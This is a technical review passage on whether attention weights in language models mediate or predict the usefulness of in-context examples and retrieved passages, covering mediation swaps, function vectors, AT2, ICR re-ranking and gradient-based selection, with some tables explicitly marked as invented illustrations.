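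In one study, attention weights carried almost the entire effect. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examined transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and steered what they computed by intervening on their internal state. A model called Ouro gave 251 right answers out of 256 with steering and none without it. When the researchers inserted only the attention weights from the steered run into the unsteered one, it gave 248 right answers. It gave none when they inserted the unsteered weights into the steered run, or when they exchanged only the values.

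In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an ordinary multiple-choice task. A persuasive passage before the options could make a model abandon a right answer. They traced this mainly to a few heads in the middle layers, such as head 24 in layer 17 of Llama-3, which copy whichever option they attend to. They patched only the attention weights of such heads and concluded that persuasion works mainly by redirecting attention from the right option to the wrong one. Attention can therefore mediate such effects in language models, though neither study used scored attempts.

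This method may create a state that no prompt would produce, because it combines weights from one run with values from another. The risk is greater if the researcher fits the intervention to maximize its effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that a fitted change can raise attention to a token even where copying the token's complete state from the other run would leave that attention low. Recorded weights are safer because the model has produced them, though with different values.

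### Function vectors and informative examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, used exchanges of this kind on question-answer examples. They studied six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained three, five or ten examples.

Their study concerns function vectors, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find the heads that produce these vectors, the researchers shuffled the labels in a prompt, which removes the information about the task. They then replaced one head's output at the last token with that head's average output there on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They selected 20 heads in Gemma 2 2B, and a prompt's function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs at the last token.

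To measure the function vector's quality, they added it to the residual stream of prompts without examples and counted the correct answers. They tried several layers and scaling factors and kept the highest accuracy.

A function vector was close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. Each contribution came from letting the last token attend only to one example and the test question, and one weight per example position was fitted across many prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean R² was at least 0.875. Contributions from the wrong prompts often still gave an R² of 0.70 to 0.80, so much of this fit reflects what all prompts for a task have in common.

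They then compared the intact model with a version in which the examples couldn't attend to one another. In the second version, the function-vector heads mostly favored more recent examples on ordinary tasks. To see whether content could override position, the researchers mixed examples that identify the task with ambiguous ones. For instance, "let → let" fits both the past tense and simple copying, while "make → made" fits only the past tense. The heads generally gave more attention to the examples that identified the task.

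The preference for informative examples grew when the examples could attend to one another. In one case with ten past-tense examples, the three informative ones received 32 per cent of the attention on examples when the examples could not attend to one another and 61 per cent when they could. Equal attention would give them 30 per cent, so the first figure shows almost no preference. In the second condition, an informative example received on average about 3.6 times as much attention as an ambiguous one. The change was smaller on some other tasks, especially English-to-Japanese translation, where attention remained almost evenly spread. On ordinary tasks with ten examples, letting the examples attend to one another mainly weakened the recency bias.

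To test what causes the preference, Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from informative examples in other prompts for the same task. They kept the query at the last token fixed and matched the examples' token counts so that no position changed. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. Giving the informative examples ambiguous keys had an analogous effect. Differences in the keys therefore caused the preference, at least when the examples could not attend to one another.

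This shows why attention differs between examples but not whether the difference improves the function vector. To test that, the researchers combined queries and keys from either version of the model with values from either version. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Queries and keys | Values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples separated | Examples separated | 0.40 |
| Examples connected | Examples separated | 0.60 |
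| Examples separated | Examples connected | 0.45 |
| Examples connected | Examples connected | 0.70 |

Connecting the examples raises accuracy by 0.30. The new queries and keys add 0.20 with the old values and 0.25 with the new ones. The new values add 0.05 with the old queries and keys and 0.10 with the new ones. The researchers divide the gain by averaging each pair, a method known as a Shapley decomposition:

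share of queries and keys = (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225

share of values = (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075

The shares always add up to the total gain, even when the two changes interact. Here the interaction is 0.05, and each share contains half of it. A study should therefore report all four accuracies along with the shares.

The next table counts the combinations of model, task and prompt design in which a share reached 0.05, or five percentage points of accuracy.

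| Share of at least 0.05 | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 93 | 25 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

On ambiguous tasks, queries and keys reached the threshold for making a difference in 146 of 180 settings, and values reached it in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither reached it in more than half of the settings. The 180 settings are not independent, because they come from only six models and five tasks.

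The results for values were mixed. On ambiguous tasks, values contributed in 22 of 30 settings in Gemma 2 9B, but in only 3 of 30 in Gemma 2 27B and 1 of 30 in Llama 3.1 8B. In some cases, the new values made the function vector worse. The counts don't separate these cases from those where values had a negligible effect, because the share is below 0.05 in both.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested where the information in the query that selects the informative examples comes from. They took the query from a run with either the examples or the test question replaced. Replacing the test question mostly reduced total attention to the examples. Replacing the examples mostly shifted attention from informative to ambiguous ones, except on a capitalisation task, where the test question mattered more. The comparison is uneven because replacing the examples changes many more tokens, but the results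 show that information from the examples can reach the last token and affect attention through that token's query. Displayed scores could affect attention to the text of the attempts in the same way.

The study is the most direct evidence here that attention to better examples can be useful, if "better" means more informative about the task. But it breaks down the benefit of letting examples attend to one another, not the benefit of replacing a poor example with a good one. It also measures the accuracy produced by an injected function vector, not the accuracy of the model's own answers. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions depend on how they selected the heads, that the tasks are simple mappings with short answers, and that they can't yet explain when values help or harm. They also have no numerical measure of ambiguity for comparing tasks.

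### A mediation test for displayed scores

A similar swap could test mediation in Kaneko and Baldwin's setting. The researcher lists eight attempts in random order and chooses two whose scores have the same number of tokens, such as attempt A with a score of 61 and attempt B with 78. A second prompt swaps these two scores and leaves everything else unchanged, so every other token keeps its position.

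The outcome is log p(A) − log p(B), which measures how much more likely the model is to repeat A than B. To calculate it, the researcher runs each prompt with each attempt as the response. They also record the attention weights of all heads in all layers at the positions that predict the response. They then rerun each prompt and response with the weights recorded for the same response after the other prompt. The numbers below are invented.

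| Attention weights from | Everything else from | log p(A) − log p(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Original prompt | −0.20 |
| Exchanged prompt | Original prompt | −0.10 |
| Original prompt | Exchanged prompt | 0.05 |
| Exchanged prompt | Exchanged prompt | 0.20 |

Exchanging the scores changes the outcome by 0.40, which shows that the model uses them. Inserting only the new attention weights into the original prompt changes it by 0.10, or 25 per cent of that effect. Putting the old weights into the exchanged prompt lowers the outcome from 0.20 to 0.05, which removes 37.5 per cent of the effect. The average of the two is about 31 per cent. The rest of the effect passes through other routes, such as the content of the score tokens or information about the scores that earlier layers copied to the final instruction.

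Replacing the weights of all heads at once prevents the other heads from compensating by redirecting their attention at these positions, as they could if only a single head were removed. Feedforward blocks can still respond, and the content that later heads copy from the response can still change.

The exchange also replaces the weights on the instruction and on earlier tokens of the response. To test only attention to the attempts, the researcher can replace only the weights on the attempts and rescale the others so that each row still sums to 1.

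Two further runs check the method. Inserting a prompt's own weights should leave its outcome unchanged, so any difference points to a programming error. Inserting weights from a prompt that swaps the scores of two other attempts should recover little of the effect on A and B. If it recovers nearly as much, the result probably comes from disturbing the model in general.

Dividing the mean recovered change by the mean total change is a more reliable way to combine many prompts than averaging their separate percentages, because a prompt with a total change of 0.01 and a recovered change of 0.03 would enter that average as 300 per cent. A bootstrap over whole prompts gives an interval for the ratio. If the mean total change is indistinguishable from zero, there is no effect for attention to mediate and the percentage is meaningless.

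Even if the percentage is high, earlier layers, rather than the heads themselves, may have selected the better attempt. The researcher can investigate this by swapping the weights in a few layers at a time, but the layers interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the total.

The same test can settle what Kaneko and Baldwin's scaling experiment left open. If the weights of the 12 score-following heads in Llama-3 8B recover 0.08 of the 0.10 that the weights of all heads recover, these heads' attention carries a fifth of the score's total effect. If their weights recover almost nothing, the heads may still matter, as the scaling experiment suggests, but because of what they copy rather than because they attend more to high scores.

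## Using attention to predict which examples help

A researcher who only wants to choose good examples doesn't need a mediation test. Attention can predict which examples help even if it doesn't mediate their effect, for instance when attention and usefulness both rise with word overlap. To test the predictions, the researcher should compare them with measured effects on held-out prompts and check that they are more accurate than predictions from simple baselines such as text similarity and position.

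When the examples are scored attempts, it is hard for attention to improve predictions of which ones help, because the prompt already includes each attempt's score. In Kaneko and Baldwin's data, attention correlates with the score at about 0.3 to 0.4, so it is less informative about the score than reading the score directly. Attention would be worth measuring only if it predicted something the score doesn't show, such as whether two good attempts are nearly identical. It can add more for question-answer pairs, which have no ratings in the prompt.

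### Learning a weight for each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a predictor of what happens when part of a prompt is missing. Their method, AT2, takes the attention that each head gives to a part of the prompt, summed over the part's tokens and averaged over the response. It multiplies each head's figure by a learned coefficient θ and adds up the results:

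score of part i = Σ_(l,h) θ_lh × a_lh(i)

Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. Suppose one head gives 0.30 to example A and 0.10 to example B, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.12. The averages are 0.16 and 0.11, so A ranks first. Now suppose removing examples shows that the second head predicts which examples help much better than the first, and training sets the coefficients to 1 and 10. The scores become 0.50 and 1.30, so B ranks first.

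To learn the coefficients, AT2 takes a response the model has written, hides each part of the prompt with probability one half, and records the new probability p of the same response. It then adds up the scores of the remaining parts to make a prediction. Training maximises the correlation between this prediction and the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An attention mask hides the parts in every layer and head, so no other token can pass on their content.

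Hiding random subsets of the examples also reveals the effect of near-identical examples, which removing one at a time would miss. If either of two such examples raises the log-odds by 1, and both together also raise them by only 1, each example adds 1 when the other is hidden and 0 when it is present, or 0.5 on average.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions and the reasoning text of a DeepSeek model. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and a gradient baseline, and was about as good as fitting a separate model to many removals for each response. Averaging did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In the group's earlier work, it came close to the removal method for some models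 but not others, so researchers can't assume that averaging will work on a new model.

Training used 2,000 prompts with 32 removals each, or roughly 64,000 forward passes. After training, scoring a new response took less than half the time of one forward pass. Fitting 2,000 responses separately, with 32 removals each, would also take 64,000 passes. But for a prompt with eight examples, measuring the effect of leaving out each one needs only eight extra passes, so measuring the effects directly takes fewer passes than training if there are fewer than 8,000 such prompts.

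The coefficients have no consistent pattern across layers. Large coefficients cluster in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model. This is another reason not to assume that useful examples are best identified from attention in the late layers, where it follows displayed scores most closely.

AT2 predicts how much an example influenced the response the model wrote, not whether the example helped. If a mislabelled example led the model to a wrong answer, removing that example makes the wrong answer less likely, so it should get a high score. To predict usefulness, the researcher has to train on the probability of the right answer. The right answer to a new question is unknown, so the attention has to come from positions before the answer, such as the tokens of the test question. Attention weights are never negative, so some coefficients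 have to be negative for harmful examples to get negative scores.

The training data should include cases that the model got wrong. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses each head's attention to predict the effect of removing image regions, but extracts that attention only from cases that the model got right. A predictor of harmful examples trained this way would have few harmful examples to learn from.

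### Ranking passages by attention

Search researchers have tested attention as a predictor more thoroughly than researchers on in-context examples have. One of their methods is ICR, from *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. It puts the candidate passages before the question and adds up the attention each passage receives from the question's tokens, over all layers and heads. It then subtracts the attention each passage receives when the question is replaced with a content-free one, "N/A".

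The next table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B. The first two datasets use nDCG@10, which rewards relevant passages near the top of the list, and the other two use the percentage of relevant passages in the top five. The initial ranking comes from a conventional search method that doesn't use the language model's attention.

| Ranking method | SciFact | FiQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
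| Initial ranking | 67.9 | 23.6 | 49.2 | 68.2 |
| Full ICR | 76.1 | 38.1 | 55.9 | 72.6 |
| Without the "N/A" subtraction | 71.3 | 28.8 | 52.1 | 64.4 |
| Attention from the last token only | 68.2 | 24.4 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| Last token only, without subtraction | 60.9 | 20.1 | 41.1 | 50.3 |

Attention improves on the initial ranking in all four datasets, but only with both refinements. Raw attention from the last token makes every ranking worse. It might still correlate positively with relevance, so a study that reported only that correlation would not show that an ordinary search method does better.

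Averaging over all heads also loses information. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention each head gives to passages known to be relevant, and kept the 16 heads with the most. On shuffled passages, using these heads instead of all heads raised the average nDCG@10 from 42.8 to 47.5 in Llama-3.1 8B and from 22.6 to 31.9 in Qwen2.5 7B. Sixteen random heads scored 37.5 and 19.9. The selection needs little data, because the top 64 heads from three separate samples of 128 questions overlapped by at least 50.

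With Llama-3.1 8B and passages in their usual order, the selected heads average 49.7 over 11 datasets, against 43.5 for Contriever, a smaller model that compares texts by their embeddings. But Contriever scores higher on three of the 11, including a set of claims about climate change, where it scores 28.0 and the selected heads score 24.1.

### From passages to examples

The method carries over to in-context examples with little change. The researcher can measure attention from the test question before the model answers, subtract the attention from a content-free run, and select heads whose attention ranks examples by their measured usefulness. The biases probably carry over too. In ICR's "N/A" run, they include a preference for both ends of the list and extra attention to titles, names and punctuation. Subtraction removes only part of the positional bias. When Karypis and colleagues reordered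 SciFact passages for Gemma-3-4B, the average Kendall's τ between the original and new attention scores was 0.285 without subtraction and 0.485 with it. A value of 1 would mean that order made no difference.

Relevance predicts usefulness less well for examples than for passages. A passage that contradicts a claim is as useful for checking it as one that supports it, and ICR outperformed a method in which the model writes out a ranking by the widest margin on contradicted claims. But a relevant example can be harmful. If its text nearly matches the test question but its label is wrong, it will probably receive a lot of attention and push the model towards the wrong answer.

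An example can also help without receiving much attention. Karypis and colleagues found that adding one worked example of the ranking task to their prompts improved attention-based ranking scores by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit appeared in how the question's tokens distributed attention over the passages, so measuring only the attention on the worked example would not have revealed it.

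### FocusICL and gradient-based selection

Attention can also guide changes to the examples themselves. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* that long lists of examples can hurt performance because they draw attention away from the test question. If the softmax exponentials add up to 1 for the question and 0.1 for each example, the question receives 56 per cent of the attention with eight examples, but only 9 per cent with 100.

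FocusICL, a method from Yuan and colleagues, masks unimportant tokens within the examples and reorganises attention among whole examples so that enough remains for the question. It needs no training, and its settings are chosen by how well the model predicts the text of the examples. They report an average improvement of 5.2 per cent over ordinary prompting, which is evidence that redirecting attention can help. To show that attention identifies the right tokens to mask, one would also have to compare the method with masking the same number of random tokens. Masking could hurt performance if it removed label words or punctuation in which earlier layers had collected an example's content.

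In *Multi-Layer Attention is the Amplifier of Demonstration Effectiveness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradients rather than attention weights to predict which examples help. In a theoretical analysis of a simplified transformer with linear attention, they found that an example has no effect if the model has already learned what it contains or if it is irrelevant to the question. Selecting examples by similarity addresses only irrelevance. Their method, GradS, chooses the examples with the largest gradient flow for a given question, which is meant to exclude both kinds. Across four models and five datasets, its average relative improvement over the strongest alternatives was 6.8 per cent, which would raise an accuracy of 50 per cent to 53.4. They also found that differences in effectiveness between examples grow from layer to layer.

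GradS uses only the size of the gradient flow, so it may select harmful examples. Another gradient method avoids this by estimating the output itself. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, starts from one prompt with input embeddings x and estimates the output f for another prompt x′ without running it:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x′ − x)

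The approximation is most accurate when the two prompts have similar embeddings. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ten examples chosen this way matched 150 chosen by a standard method, and memory use fell from 47 to 13 GB. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) instead uses gradients to choose one set of examples for a whole task, which avoids repeating the selection for each question.

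These studies used different tasks and baselines, so their results don't show whether gradients or attention predict usefulness better. Using attention takes less compute than using gradients once the coefficients have been learned. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 was more than eight times as fast as a single backward pass, which any gradient method needs.

Text similarity is a serious alternative to both. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* found that selectors trained to find good examples rely mainly on similarity between the inputs and similarity between the outputs. If trained selectors mostly learn similarity, an attention-based predictor may also be measuring similarity, but with more computation.

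### A validation procedure

A small study can show whether attention is worth using for a particular model and prompt format.

1. Draw 200 test questions from several tasks and give each one eight randomly chosen examples in random order.
2. Run each full prompt, record the log-probability of the right answer and save each head's attention from the question to each example.
3. Hide one example at a time from all later tokens in every layer and record the log-probability again. The fall is that example's measured usefulness. With eight examples, this takes nine runs per prompt, or 1,800 in all.
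4. Divide the prompts into two halves that share no questions or examples, with every task in both.
5. Fit the predictor on one half. This half provides only 800 measured effects, fewer than the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so select a few heads or penalise large coefficients.
6. In the other half, calculate the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured usefulness within each prompt, and average it by task.
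7. Do the same for position, length and text similarity, and for a model that combines these three, with and without attention.

The last comparison shows whether attention improves the prediction. A bootstrap over whole prompts gives a confidence interval for the difference. The invented correlations below show why results should be reported separately for each task.

| Predictor | Sentiment | Translation | Mathematics | Average |
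|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Text similarity | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Average attention | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Attention with learned coefficients | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Learned attention is clearly better than text similarity at predicting which examples help for sentiment, equal to it for translation, and useless for mathematics. It looks no better on average, but it is worth using for sentiment only.

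Predictions that correlate well with the examples' usefulness may still not lead to better answers, because the differences in usefulness may be too small to matter. The researcher should also drop the examples with the lowest predictions and compare the resulting accuracy with that from dropping the same number at random. The comparison should include a prompt with no examples, since *What Makes In-Context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning* found that examples sometimes lower performance.

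### New models, formats and longer prompts

The coefficients are specific to particular heads, so a new model needs new ones. Even the simpler choice of whether to subtract a content-free run may not transfer between models. On NevIR, a set of search questions with negations, Karypis and colleagues found that subtraction raised nDCG@10 from 0.490 to 0.600 in Gemma-3-4B but lowered it from 0.700 to 0.655 in Llama-3.1 8B.

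Changing the task seems to matter less, at least among tasks that involve finding information in a text. AT2 performed about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself. Using scored attempts is less similar to these tasks, so the same heads may not work for it.

Changing the prompt format can hurt performance more. On InstructIR, where each question comes with a long description of the user, the usual subtraction lowered Gemma's nDCG@10 from 0.578 to 0.275. Leaving the description out of the content-free run raised it to 0.825. Moving the instructions from before the passages to beside the question, so that their attention also counted towards the ranking, improved some results by more than 0.4. A predictor fitted to prompts that end with an instruction may therefore fail when the instruction comes first.

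Longer prompts weaken the signal even when the model and task stay the same. Zhang and colleagues selected heads at one length and tested them at another, and obtained these nDCG@10 scores on two search datasets:

| Heads | Llama-3.1 8B, 32,000 tokens | Llama-3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5 7B, 32,000 tokens | Qwen2.5 7B, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 66.7 | 56.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |
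| Selected on shorter prompts | 70.1 | 63.9 | 51.9 | 25.3 |
| Selected on longer prompts | 68.8 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 29.1 |

Reselecting the heads on longer prompts recovers about half the loss in Llama but only a seventh in Qwen, whose original limit was 32,000 tokens. A researcher who goes from eight examples to several hundred should therefore repeat the whole validation at the new length, including the comparison with text similarity.
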